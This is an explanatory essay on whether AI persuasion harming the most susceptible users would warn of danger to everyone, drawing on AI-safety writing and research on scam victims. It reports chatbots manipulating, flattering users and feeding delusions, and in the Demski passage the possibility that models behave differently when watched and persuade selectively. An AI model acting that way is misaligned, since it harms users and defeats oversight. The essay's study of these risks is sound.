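# Would dangerous AI persuasion show up first among the most susceptible users?

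## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. Most concern centres on chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies. People ask these chatbots about money, health and politics, and some talk to them for hours a day. Writers on AI risk have asked for years whether such a system could become persuasive enough to sway almost anyone. A narrower question is whether there would be any warning signs.

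Suppose a chatbot could talk one user in 100,000 into a ruinous decision, such as putting a pension into a worthless scheme or stopping a medicine that controls an illness. Among 100 million users, 1,000 would make such a decision, while the rest would notice nothing wrong. That rate is at least plausible. Scott Alexander's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, published on Astral Codex Ten, used a survey of blog readers to estimate that each year about one person in 100,000 becomes fully psychotic after using a chatbot, despite having no known risk factors.

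Perhaps everyone is susceptible to AI persuasion to some degree, and those 1,000 people are among the most susceptible. A more persuasive chatbot would then sway less susceptible people too, so the 1,000 cases would be a warning to everyone else. Or perhaps those people had a particular illness or trouble that the chatbot set off, and a more persuasive chatbot would affect more people with the same trouble but nobody else. They would still need help, but we could infer little from their number about how easily AI could sway other people.

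### Persuasion, and who is open to it

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Google DeepMind, treats persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and leaves the listener free to weigh them, as when a salesman shows a customer an accurate table of fees. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the listener's ability to reason, as when the salesman invents a midnight deadline. Coercion is not a form of persuasion, because it works by restricting what the person can choose.

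*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that some authors use "persuasion" only for rational persuasion. A broader sense that includes non-rational influence is more practical, because a person or model instructed to change someone's mind will probably use both. It also covers a chatbot that leads someone to ruin using only true statements.

Akbulut and colleagues describe two ways manipulation can do harm. The process is itself harmful because it fails to respect the person's capacity to decide. A harmful outcome follows only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action goes against the person's interests. The idea of an early warning concerns outcomes, but experiments can't test for ruinous ones because no ethics board would let researchers cause them. The 10,101 participants in the DeepMind study gave their views on public policies, divided imaginary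 money between invented investment funds, or chose between invented supplements, with a small bonus at stake. Ruinous outcomes occur only among real users, which is much of the reason for studying them.

The same study separates how often a model manipulates (propensity) from how well the manipulation works (efficacy). It measured propensity by counting replies that contained any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. It measured efficacy by comparing how many people changed their beliefs or took some action after talking to the model with how many did so after reading a set of information cards. Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

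Persuasive capability is how far a system can move people when directed to try. Propensity is how often it tries to persuade or manipulate in ordinary use. The DeepMind experiments only approximate ordinary use because the model always had a hidden goal, even when its instructions did not mention manipulative cues, whereas most people who use a chatbot are not talking to one that has been told to change their minds. A very capable system might rarely try to persuade anyone, and a mediocre one could do a lot of damage if it flattered everyone.

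Susceptibility is how likely a person is to be moved by a given attempt at a given time. A vulnerable user is one whose condition or circumstances raise either the chance of harm or how severe it would be. The two overlap, but a person can be vulnerable without being unusually susceptible. For example, a retired man living on his savings may be no easier to convince than his working neighbour, but he cannot earn back any money he lost. Exposure is how many attempts reach a person and how long those attempts last.

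The number of harmed users could double with no change in the model's persuasive capability if the service doubled its users, conversations grew longer, an update made the model more flattering, or more lonely people signed up.

### How persuasive is dangerous?

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) gives some of the most concrete descriptions of what most people who fear AI persuasion have in mind, as opposed to ruin for one user in 100,000. In its test for "highly competent" persuasion, a person from a modern industrial society first learns that they will be talking to an AI with a simulated face, that it can produce realistic fake videos, and that it may be lying to them. They then talk for as long as they like. The system passes if, about half the time, the person comes away trusting it above other sources of information for at least the next few days. The system need not convince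 them permanently, as long as it gets them to return before the effect wears off.

"Moderately competent" persuasion is slower and takes two forms. One is a companion. After some months of free use, about half of people have an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, except that somebody else controls the opinions it expresses. The other is an assistant that is reliably right about things its users can check. About half of users then also trust it on things they can't check, and let it filter what they read.

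Each description puts the chance at about one half, so each concerns ordinary people rather than a small minority. "Dangerous persuasion" can then mean the ability to do something of this kind to a large share of the people who encounter it. Anyone who treats harm to one person in 100,000 as a warning of that ability is inferring from a rate 50,000 times lower than one in two.

Barnes, writing before ChatGPT existed, thought such systems were possible rather than likely. She gave a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would be feasible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and 30% each for the companion and the assistant. She called these "very made-up numbers".

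Her main reason for doubt was evolutionary. Our ancestors gained by manipulating one another and lost by being manipulated, so selection should have favoured people who were hard to fool, leaving few easy ways to manipulate them. The record of deliberate attempts at persuasion fits this reasonably well. Political canvassing in the United States has small effects, if any, only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017, and the CIA's MKUltra programme had little success finding methods of extreme manipulation.

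Barnes applies the argument only to short interactions with a party the listener has no reason to trust. Friends and spouses probably have far more influence than strangers, and the shortage of human hours for one-to-one conversation has kept that kind of influence from spreading, but chatbots don't have this limit. Finnveden adds in *Project ideas* that an AI could draw on vastly more experience of conversation than any human has had. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) challenges the argument's premise and proposes that chatbots may bypass epistemic vigilance, the checks people apply to what others tell them.

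Selection also leaves variation, so a minority may have weak defences even if the typical person has good ones. The evolutionary argument therefore does not rule out harm to a few people, but it raises doubt about whether that harm would spread. Barnes herself notices a possible weak spot. Brain damage, drugs and mental illness can all produce convictions that no amount of contrary evidence will change, and she wonders whether the question of whom to trust lies close to these "natural" delusions, which might be part of what happens in cults.

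### Who reads present harm as a warning?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, states the claim most plainly. It grants that the people whom current chatbots sway are probably more mentally ill than average, and supposes that smarter models will sway more people who are not. It presents this as a reasonable guess and offers no mechanism. *What parasitic AI might tell us about LLMs persuasion* treats cases in which a chatbot persona gains a hold over its user as a "window" on how dangerous near-superhuman persuasion might be. It does offer a mechanism, but one that concerns the models rather than their users. Companies train chatbots on the answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer persuasive answers.

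In May 2026, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt made a fuller case in *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, which defines cognitive security as people's ability to keep control of their beliefs and actions. He writes that many of the present effects fall on children, the elderly and people with existing mental health problems, and he expects more people to become vulnerable as AI improves, "in the worst case, everyone".

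Steinhardt also names people who do not fit the pattern, including a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup who sent fraudsters $25.6 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. He calls this person a typical finance professional. The case supports his view that the danger is general, but it fits less well with the idea that the most susceptible people are affected first. It also involved human criminals using AI to impersonate colleagues, which differs from a chatbot persuading someone through conversation.

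Steinhardt also argues that if AI can exploit adults, it can exploit children too, so child-safety campaigners and people worried about extreme risks need many of the same institutions. That seems right, but the early-warning claim depends on a harder inference, from children or other vulnerable users to everybody else.

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, has also used the word "warning." Milmo (2025), in *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*, reports him saying that the suicide of the American teenager Adam Raine, after months of conversation with ChatGPT, points to basic problems in controlling AI. This is a claim about propensity, or what AI tends to do. The book's online supplement, *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), says that chatbots feed delusions even though they can explain why that is wrong and their makers want them to stop.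 The supplement finds only "a small amount of evidence" in these cases about whether AI could manipulate healthy people. Even if Soares is right about control, we learn very little from these cases about persuasive capability.

Some writers think superhuman persuasion and chatbot-linked psychosis have little to do with each other. *My brush with superhuman persuasion* recounts how users of a prediction market spent a month talking the writer into a decision he had promised to resist, helped by about $4,000 in donations to charity. He takes superhuman persuasion to mean something like getting people to do what they have firmly decided not to do. In the comments, he calls chatbot-linked psychosis "a different class of problem", since other technologies have also set off psychosis in people prone to it without persuading anyone of anything. *Healthy AI relationships as a microcosm* attributes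 chatbots' encouragement of delusions to training meant to make them friendly and enthusiastic.

An article from McGill University describes ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist largely by turning people's statements back into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote in 1976 that very short exposures to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking". If a program that simple could do this, reports of delusion do not by themselves show that an AI is persuasive.

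### The argument in four premises

For harm among the most susceptible users to warn of danger to people in general, four things have to be true.

1. People differ in susceptibility, and the differences last long enough to matter.
2. As AI becomes more persuasive, it harms the most susceptible people first.
3. What works on them later works on other people.
4. Someone can see the harm, and attribute it to AI, in time to act.

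People almost certainly differ in how susceptible they are, but it is much less clear that the differences last. A commenter on Steinhardt's essay describes a man who used ChatGPT for four hours a day and gave it up naturally once his romantic anxiety had gone. If he is typical, susceptibility is temporary. Research on scam victims and cult recruits could show this by finding that no stable trait predicts who gives in, or that past victims are no more likely than anyone else to fall for the next attempt. A count of harm would then reflect who happened to be going through a bad period rather than who is lastingly fragile. That would refute the premise that the differences last, but it would not be especially reassuring, because nearly everyone has bad periods.

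The claim assumes that the most susceptible users would be harmed first, which could be false in several ways. A more persuasive system might move everybody by about the same amount, or might move careful readers most because it argues from evidence. It might also target whoever is most useful. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* confidently predicts that the circle of victims will widen, but it names the heads of AI companies as the "first and most obvious targets" and describes them as unusually easy to win over. Experiments that compare stronger and weaker models on the same kinds of people can help test this premise, as can a record of who was harmed first. The most susceptible people would also have to be harmed well before the average person, because a lead of only a few weeks would be too short to warn anyone.

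Steinhardt and the doubters probably disagree most about whether the harm would then spread. Alexander's discussion of bipolar disorder shows how it might not. Most people who miss a night's sleep are more tired the next day, but a few become less tired with each lost night, until they are manic. Keeping a whole town awake would cause mania in those few and only tiredness in everyone else. If chatbots cause harm in a similar way, better chatbots may harm more of the people who have the trait without ever harming those who lack it. The premise gains support if, as models become more capable, people with no history of illness and no unusual exposure make up a growing share of the victims. It loses some if the total rises while the mix of victims stays the same.

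The harm is hard to detect because much of it would have happened anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares note that about 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives, and that ChatGPT alone was approaching 200 million daily users in August 2025. On those figures, about six million of its users would have an episode at some point even without using a chatbot. Victims of successful manipulation may also not complain, since they have to notice a change before they feel tricked.

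The harm could fall while capability rises. Abram Demski notes in *abramdemski's Shortform* that newer models seem less liable to induce psychosis. One of several possibilities raised there, a pessimistic one, is that the models have become better at guessing when someone is watching and persuade more selectively. A drop in harm for that reason would mislead anyone relying on harm as an indicator. Measurement could also be slow. Another commenter on Steinhardt's essay favours surveying users repeatedly over several years, but concedes that the results would tend to lag behind the actual effects.

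## Which people lose money to scams?

Scams are probably the largest record of deliberate persuasion that ends in real losses. A scammer has to persuade a stranger to hand over money, usually with a false story, and most strangers refuse. Burnes, Henderson and colleagues (2017), in *Prevalence of Financial Fraud and Scams Among Older Adults in the United States*, pooled a dozen studies and estimated that about one older American in 18 falls for a fraud or scam in a given year. If susceptibility is a lasting trait, researchers should be able to measure differences between people who pay and people who refuse, ideally before the scammer calls.

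### Age

American complaint figures show that elderly people lose more money to scams than younger people do, but not more often. Many people still picture the typical victim as elderly.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, collects fraud complaints from the public. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes the agency's newest figures. People aged 60 and over reported losing just over $3 billion in 2025, about five times as much as in 2020. They filed about 470,000 fraud reports, but only about 123,000 of those, roughly a quarter, mentioned a loss.

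The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), which covers complaints from 2024, adjusts for the size of each age group and finds that adults under 60 reported losing money more often than older adults did. Older adults were much more likely to report a scam in which they lost nothing. The agency suggests that they may be better at keeping their money when a scammer reaches them, more willing to report a failed attempt, or both. In *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, on the consumer site fraud.org, 51% of complaints from people aged 19 and under involved a loss, against 21% from people aged 80 and over. The median loss was $189 for the youngest group and $1,650 for the oldest.

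The FBI keeps a separate count of internet crime, and its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) breaks down complaints and losses by age. Dividing losses by complaints gives the average loss per complaint for each age group.

| Age | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,000 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
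| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $18,000 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,000 |

The last row has the most complaints partly because it covers everyone aged 60 and over, while most of the other rows cover ten years each. The counts also include crimes that don't work by persuasion. For example, about two-fifths of the complaints from people under 20 are about extortion, such as threats to publish someone's private photographs, which is coercion.

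The rise in average loss with age is harder to dismiss, because it also appears within a single type of crime. People in their twenties who complained of investment fraud lost about $27,000 on average, while people in their fifties lost about $137,000. The most likely reason is that older people have more money to lose. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*, notes that baby boomers, now aged 62 to 80, hold about 51% of American wealth, while millennials hold 11%. According to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026), 6% of older victims lost $100,000 or more, but those losses made up 70% of the age group's total.

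Age therefore makes people more vulnerable, because a successful scam costs them more, but it doesn't clearly make them more susceptible. Surveys leave some doubt about susceptibility. In a survey of 1,696 adults by AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, 41% of those aged 50 and over said they had been victims, compared with 35% of those aged 18 to 49. That is the reverse of the FTC's pattern, though older people have had more years in which to meet a scammer. *Contrary to Psychological and Popular Opinion*, a 2014 review of earlier research by Ross, Grossmann and Schryer, found no compelling evidence that consumer fraud falls disproportionately on the old.

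Complaints that mention AI follow much the same pattern. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of them, compared with 20% of all complaints to the FBI. Yet they accounted for $352 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses, according to AARP's *New FBI Report*. These numbers are small compared with the overall totals, and they depend on victims knowing that AI played a part. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved.

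### Cognition and dementia

Differences among older people look more informative than differences between older and younger people. Most of the evidence comes from Rush University in Chicago, where researchers test older volunteers every year and examine the brains of those who die.

James, Boyle and Bennett (2014), in *Correlates of Susceptibility to Scams in Older Adults Without Dementia*, asked 639 volunteers to rate their agreement with five statements on a seven-point scale. According to the Penn Memory Center, one statement is about answering the telephone whenever it rings, even when the caller is unknown, and another is about having difficulty ending a call from a telemarketer. Susceptibility was higher among the oldest volunteers and lower among those with better cognition, higher incomes, more social support, greater well-being, and more knowledge of money and health.

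A person's scam susceptibility score reflects how their cognition has changed over time as well as its current level. *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons* used about five and a half years of earlier cognitive test results from more than 400 people without dementia. Those whose cognition had declined faster were more susceptible to scams. The association was about as strong among the 334 people with no sign of cognitive impairment, so it does not depend on those who were already impaired.

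The group then asked whether the questionnaire could predict dementia. Rush University's *Scam Susceptibility May Be Early Sign of Dementia* reports that the researchers followed 935 people without dementia for an average of six years. During that time, 152 developed Alzheimer's dementia and another 255 developed mild cognitive impairment, a smaller loss of mental ability. People with low scam awareness had about twice the risk of those with high awareness. 2 Minute Medicine's *Poor scam awareness may be associated with increased risk of dementia* gives a hazard ratio of 1.56 for dementia (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.01), meaning that each extra point towards low awareness went with a 56% higher rate of developing dementia. Among the 264 people who died during the study, low awareness also went with more of the brain changes typical of Alzheimer's disease.

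In a larger follow-up, *Scam susceptibility is associated with a markedly accelerated onset of Alzheimer's disease* (2025), Boyle, Wang and colleagues tracked 1,092 people for a mean of five years, and 188 of them developed Alzheimer's dementia. Using a statistical model, they estimated the average age of onset at 90.9 for people with high susceptibility to scams and 98.2 for people with low susceptibility. Many people die before either age, so the seven-year gap is best read as a measure of how strong the association is. The association held after the researchers adjusted for general cognition, sex and education. Scam awareness may therefore reflect something that ordinary cognitive tests miss, perhaps a change in social judgement.

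None of this shows directly that people with low scores lose more money, since someone can answer every call from an unknown number and never send money to a scammer. 2 Minute Medicine points out that nobody had checked the awareness scale against actual victimisation, that the study excluded more than half of the people eligible, and that those who remained were largely white.

Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) came closer to a real test in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*. Posing as an invented government agency, they contacted 644 Rush volunteers, whose average age was about 85, by post, email and telephone about supposed suspicious activity on their benefits. About 69% did not engage, 15% engaged but were sceptical, and 16% engaged without apparent scepticism. That last group had the lowest scam awareness, which suggests the questionnaire does measure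 something about behaviour. The scam was mild, though, and nobody lost any money.

Smaller studies found broadly similar patterns. In *Practical judgment in aging*, a study of 93 people aged 60 to 90, those with better everyday judgement had fallen or nearly fallen for scams less often. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, older people with both lower cognition and a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's were more vulnerable to fraudulent emails that try to get people to click a link.

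This is the best evidence that some differences in susceptibility last. A person in the early stages of Alzheimer's will probably be at least as easy to deceive next year as this year. But the evidence covers only one reason people are deceived, and mostly in people over 70. It does little to explain why a healthy 35-year-old sends money to a stranger, and most people who report losses are under 60.

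The Rush researchers treat a person's susceptibility as a warning about that same person's future, which makes sense for a disease that progresses within one brain. Their results give no reason to expect that if people with early Alzheimer's are deceived, people without it will be deceived later.

### Loneliness

Loneliness plausibly makes people more vulnerable to scams. A lonely person may welcome a friendly caller and has fewer people to ask for a second opinion. This link is difficult to test, because losing one's savings and hiding the loss from one's family could make anybody lonely. If a survey measures loneliness only after the fraud, researchers can't use it to tell which came first.

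Another weakness of many studies is that they compare victims with people whom no scammer ever approached. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) avoided this by surveying 1,408 people in the United States and Canada who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles complaints about businesses. Of these, 47% had not engaged with the scam, 30% had engaged but lost nothing, and 23% had lost money. Those who lost money tended to be more socially isolated, under more financial strain and less knowledgeable about finance than the rest.

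That makes it less likely that lonely people show up among victims only because scammers contact them more. It does not show whether the loneliness came before the scam, because people answered the questions about loneliness afterward. The sample also includes only people who filed reports, and the loneliest victims may have nobody to suggest filing one.

*Is Psychological Vulnerability Related to the Experience of Fraud in Older Adults?* (Lichtenberg, Stickney and Paulson, 2013) used information collected before the fraud, from about 4,400 older participants in a long-running national survey. Over a five-year period, 4.5% of them reported being victims of fraud. Among those who had earlier shown both marked depression and very low satisfaction with their social lives, 14% reported fraud, compared with 4.1% of everyone else.

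Depression combined with something close to loneliness therefore preceded the fraud and was associated with about three times the risk, a large ratio for this literature. But those percentages imply that the high-risk group made up only about 4% of the sample, or fewer than 200 people, and included roughly one in eight victims. The researchers would not have identified the rest as high-risk. And 86% of the high-risk group reported no fraud.

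*The Online Dating Romance Scam* (Buchanan and Whitty, 2014) found that loneliness did not distinguish victims of romance fraud from non-victims, although loneliness ought to matter most in this kind of fraud, where a scammer poses as a lover and then asks for money. Buchanan and Whitty gave psychological questionnaires to 853 users of online dating and 397 members of a support group for victims. Victims were more likely to idealise romantic partners. Perhaps people who use dating sites are already lonelier than average, so loneliness helps explain who meets the scammer but adds little to explaining who pays. Some respondents had suffered badly even though they lost no money, so the scam itself probably causes at least part of the distress that surveys find among victims.

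Loneliness probably raises the risk of losing money to a scam, mainly for older people who are also depressed, but by less than a comparison of victims with the general public would suggest.

### Knowledge, impulsiveness and the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale

People who know more about money are slightly better at detecting fraud. In *Financial Literacy and Fraud Detection*, Engels, Kumar and Philip (2020) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in financial knowledge, roughly the difference between an average person and someone who knows more than five-sixths of the population, was associated with a three-percentage-point increase in the chance of detecting fraud. Careful everyday budgeting made almost no difference.

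Victims of some scams even seem to know more about the subject than non-victims do. The *Investor Fraud Study* (Consumer Fraud Research Group, 2006), carried out for a foundation set up by the American securities industry's regulator, found that victims of investment fraud answered more questions about finance correctly than non-victims did. *The Psychology of Scams* (Lea, Fischer and Evans, 2009), a report for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, noted that victims often knew more than average about the area the scam involved. For instance, people who enter legitimate prize draws seemed more likely to fall for a fake one.

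Interest in investing could account for much of this. Someone who reads about shares all weekend will come across more investment offers, good and bad, than someone who keeps all their money in a current account. Overconfidence may also contribute. Either way, a plan to identify susceptible people by testing their knowledge would fail for investment fraud, the type that costs Americans most.

The evidence on impulsiveness is more consistent. *Low Self-Control, Routine Activities, and Fraud Victimization* (Holtfreter, Reisig and Pratt, 2008) reports a survey of 922 adults in Florida that treated being a target and being a victim as separate outcomes. People who bought more things remotely, such as by telephone or online, were more likely to become targets. People with low self-control were no more likely to become targets, but they were more likely to become victims. These results are what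 we would expect if shopping habits affect exposure and self-control affects susceptibility.

Whitty (2019) reached a compatible result in *Predicting Susceptibility to Cyber-Fraud Victimhood*, with a much bigger sample of 11,780 people. Victims scored higher on measures of addiction and on two aspects of impulsiveness (acting rashly when upset and seeking new sensations). They also spent more time on online activities that bring people into contact with scammers. These surveys were taken at one point in time, so they share the problem that being scammed may change how people describe themselves.

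Enjoying hard thinking, which psychologists call "need for cognition", may not protect people from scams. Lea and colleagues found that victims reported putting more mental effort into a scam offer than non-victims did. Most non-victims throw the letter away after a glance. Only someone who takes the offer seriously has reason to study it, and studying a well-made lie carefully may do more harm than good. If so, this matters for AI, because a chatbot can answer every objection a careful reader raises.

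Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018) tried to bring many of these traits together in *We Will Make You Like Our Research*. Their Susceptibility to Persuasion scale grew out of earlier work by Modic on why people comply with internet scams. The second version contains 54 statements, borrowed mostly from existing questionnaires in psychology and behavioural economics, which people rate according to how well they agree. The statements form ten subscales:

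- thinking ahead before acting
- self-control
- sensation seeking
- attitude to risk
- need for consistency, the wish to act in line with what one has said or done before
- sensitivity to social influence
- liking for people similar to oneself
- attitude to advertising
- need for cognition
- need to feel unique

People's answers to the questionnaire are consistent with one another and relate to other measures roughly as they should. This makes the scale reliable, meaning that it measures something consistently, but it doesn't establish that high scorers will later lose money. Testing that would require giving people the questionnaire and then recording their losses over time. A single total also calls for some caution because the scale has ten parts. A person who scores high on sensation seeking and low on need for consistency might fall for an exciting investment but resist a salesman's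 reminder of an earlier promise, while another person with the same total might do the reverse.

### Romance fraud and investment fraud

Different scams often have different kinds of victims. In the FTC's 2024 figures, adjusted for population size, people aged 60 and over were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to fake technical support. They were also nearly three times as likely to report losses to prize or lottery scams, and 39% more likely to report losses to romance scams. But they were much less likely to report losses to investment scams, job scams or fraudulent online shops.

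Complaints to the FBI show a similar pattern. People aged 60 and over filed 44% of the complaints about romance and similar confidence frauds but only 23% of those about investment fraud. This is partly because people of different ages are looking for different things; few retired people, for example, are looking for a job.

*Do You Love Me?* (Whitty, 2018) compared romance scam victims with people who had never fallen for a mass-marketing scam. The victims tended to be middle-aged, well-educated women. They scored higher on acting rashly when emotional, on sensation seeking and on signs of an addictive disposition. The FBI's complainants are older, but surveys and complaints reach different people. A retired widow who has lost her home has more reason to call the FBI than a 45-year-old woman who lost $500.

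Investment victims are a different group. *Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud* (DeLiema, Shadel and Pak, 2020) compared about 200 known victims with about 800 ordinary investors. The victims cared more about wealth as a sign of success and took more investment risks, including buying in response to unsolicited sales approaches. The *Investor Fraud Study* had earlier found that investment victims were more often married men with a degree and a good income, whereas lottery victims were more often older women who lived alone on lower incomes.

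Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion of the $20.9 billion that Americans reported losing to internet crime in 2025, more than any other type, while romance fraud accounted for $0.9 billion. Victims of investment fraud can be educated married men with savings, whom few people would consider vulnerable. An agency that watched only isolated widows for signs that scammers were becoming more persuasive would miss most of the losses.

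### Gaps in the evidence

Most victims never complain to anyone official. The FTC cites surveys in which only 4.8% of fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. It also cites a more direct check, which matched the customer records of nine fraudulent businesses to its complaints database. About 2% of victims had reported the fraud where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% where it was higher. Victims' average loss was below $10,000 at all nine businesses, so nobody knows the reporting rate for the largest losses, which make up nearly all the money lost.

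Estimates of total losses depend heavily on assumptions about underreporting. The FTC estimated that older adults lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion to fraud in 2024, including unreported losses. It reached the low figure by assuming that everyone who lost at least $10,000 reported it, and the high figure by applying the 6.7% reporting rate to every loss of $1,000 or more. For 2025 the range is $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion.

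Some people report scams more readily than others, and this matters more for working out who is susceptible. When the FTC made its complaints website easier to use, complaints rose, and the share from older adults rose most. The design of a web form can therefore change how old victims appear to be. Rijo adds that only about 46% of fraud reports in 2025 gave an age. Someone else, often a relative or carer, filed about 16% of the 2024 reports for people aged 80 and over, and the median loss in those reports was $6,000. Other victims of that age presumably have nobody to report for them and appear in no database.

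Surveys find some of the missing victims, but others may have forgotten the scam, be too ashamed to answer honestly, or still believe in the investment. Those who do report a scam describe themselves as they are afterwards, when they may be poorer, sadder and warier because of it.

The choice of comparison group also affects what a study can show about susceptibility. If a study finds more victims among frequent online shoppers, but non-shoppers never met the scam, the result shows who was exposed and not who would have resisted. The research by DeLiema and Holtfreter on people who had met a scammer, and the Rush study, in which an invented agency contacted everyone in the sample, therefore deserve more weight than larger surveys that compare victims with the general public. Some differences remain even in these studies, because scammers choose whom to pursue and the same person may respond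 differently in a bad week.

### How much do traits explain, and is there one general susceptibility?

*The Psychology of Internet Fraud Victimisation* (Norris, Brookes and Dowell, 2019) is a systematic review of research on online fraud. The research was patchy, and much of it tested how people judge suspicious emails in artificial tasks. The review found no personality trait that reliably distinguished victims from other people. It gives no single percentage for how much personal traits explain who falls victim, because the studies measured different things in different ways.

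The individual studies suggest that measured traits explain a small share of the variation in who loses money to scams. Lichtenberg and colleagues found that depressed people with unsatisfying social lives had triple the risk, which is about as large as these effects get outside cognitive decline. Even so, most people in that group were not scammed, and most victims did not belong to it. The effect of financial knowledge, three percentage points, is smaller still. Some of the unexplained variation must come from chance and circumstance, but some may come from lasting differences that short questionnaires measure badly, so weak prediction does not prove that people are about equally susceptible.

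Data on repeat victims suggest bigger differences between people. In Whitty's sample of 11,780 people, 1,057 had fallen for at least one online fraud, and 329 of those had fallen for more than one. That is more than six times the number of repeat victims, about 50, that we would expect if everyone had the same chance of falling for a fraud each time, regardless of what had happened before.

Some people are clearly more likely than others to lose money to scams. They may be more susceptible, but greater exposure to scams would produce the same pattern, and exposure is known to vary. The victims in Whitty's study spent more time where scammers operate. The FBI also describes "recovery scams", in which criminals go back to people who have already lost money and offer to retrieve it for a fee, so a first loss can cause a second attempt. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have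 to send the same scam attempts to past victims and to comparable people who had never fallen for one.

The main evidence against a single general susceptibility is that different groups lose money to different scams. Older adults lose money to fake technical support far more often than younger adults, but to job scams much less often. Financial knowledge seems to protect people in general, yet it is more common among victims of investment scams. A weaker kind of general susceptibility could still exist. Poor impulse control turns up among victims of several types of fraud, and early cognitive decline plausibly makes a person easier to deceive about almost anything. These traits would raise a person's risk by some amount for every scam, but much of the remaining risk would depend on the particular scam.

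This makes it difficult to say in advance which users are most susceptible to AI persuasion. A chatbot that acts as a devoted partner might first harm people who idealise their lovers, while one that gives confident financial advice might first harm well-read investors. Anyone who monitors only one group because it looks fragile could miss harm to the other.

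## How much depends on the moment and the approach rather than the person?

Personal traits explain only a small share of who loses money to scams. Much of the rest probably depends on when the scam arrives and how the scammer goes about it. A woman who would usually hang up on a scammer might pay one a month after her husband's funeral.

*Betting on Scams* (Levy, 2025) retells the story of Eve, who met "Michael" on a dating app. Her marriage had broken down, her friends lived far away, and poor health had forced her to give up her job. Michael said he was a soldier and that the United Nations had posted him to South Sudan. He sent her a picture of a box full of gold bars and asked for £5,000 to ship the gold to England. Eve didn't send the £5,000, but she repeatedly sent smaller amounts, including £1,200 for his travel. Levy, a philosopher, thinks she was vulnerable but that her judgement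 wasn't impaired.

Bereavement, debt and illness could all make a scam more likely to succeed. A new widow may have lost the one person who would have told her to hang up, and a man in debt has more reason to hope that an offer of easy money is real. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, since researchers can't assign people to lose a spouse. Even the long-running American survey that measured depression before the fraud doesn't show whether the depressed respondents were going through a bad year or had been depressed for decades.

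### Strong emotion, time pressure and good timing

Emotion is easier to study because researchers can induce it. Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017) had 231 people, about half aged 65 to 85 and the rest 30 to 40, play a computer game in which quick key presses won money (*Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*). The researchers rigged the game so that some players lost a few dollars early in each round and then gradually won money to applause, which was meant to excite them, while others won early and then gradually lost money to booing. A third group played for very little money and heard no sounds.

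After each of eight rounds, the players saw an advertisement that the FTC had judged misleading. They rated how much they believed it and how likely they would be to buy the product if cost didn't matter. Among the 139 people who reacted to the game as intended, both excitement and unpleasant arousal raised willingness to buy by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effect did not differ significantly between the age groups. Neither emotion changed how much people believed the advertisements.

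The effect was weaker when the researchers included all participants, and analyzing only those who reacted strongly loses some of the protection that random assignment provides. Participants also didn't spend any money. However, the emotion was unrelated to the products, and a scammer can usually have a stronger effect by making someone excited or frightened about the offer itself.

Time pressure also seems to make people more susceptible on average. In *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025), average susceptibility on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.70 for emails with an urgent message and 0.53 for those without. Urgency had a bigger effect than any other feature the study examined. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that victims were more likely to pay when the scammer hurried them, though its sample was too small for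 a useful estimate of the effect's size.

An average can hide opposite reactions to the same tactic. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people about personalised phishing emails written by language models. Of the comments that judged urgency one way or the other, 52.4% were positive and 47.6% were negative. One participant said a 48-hour deadline "got me thinking". Another asked, "Why must this be urgent? why the pressure?"

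Pressure can also build over hours. Levy describes the case of Charlotte Cowles, a financial journalist who put $50,000 in cash in a shoebox and handed it to a stranger after callers kept her on the phone for nearly five hours. The callers opened with a plausible story about identity theft, knew her home address and social security number, and warned her not to tell anyone. By the time the story became absurd, she was exhausted and frightened, which Levy thinks impaired her reasoning.

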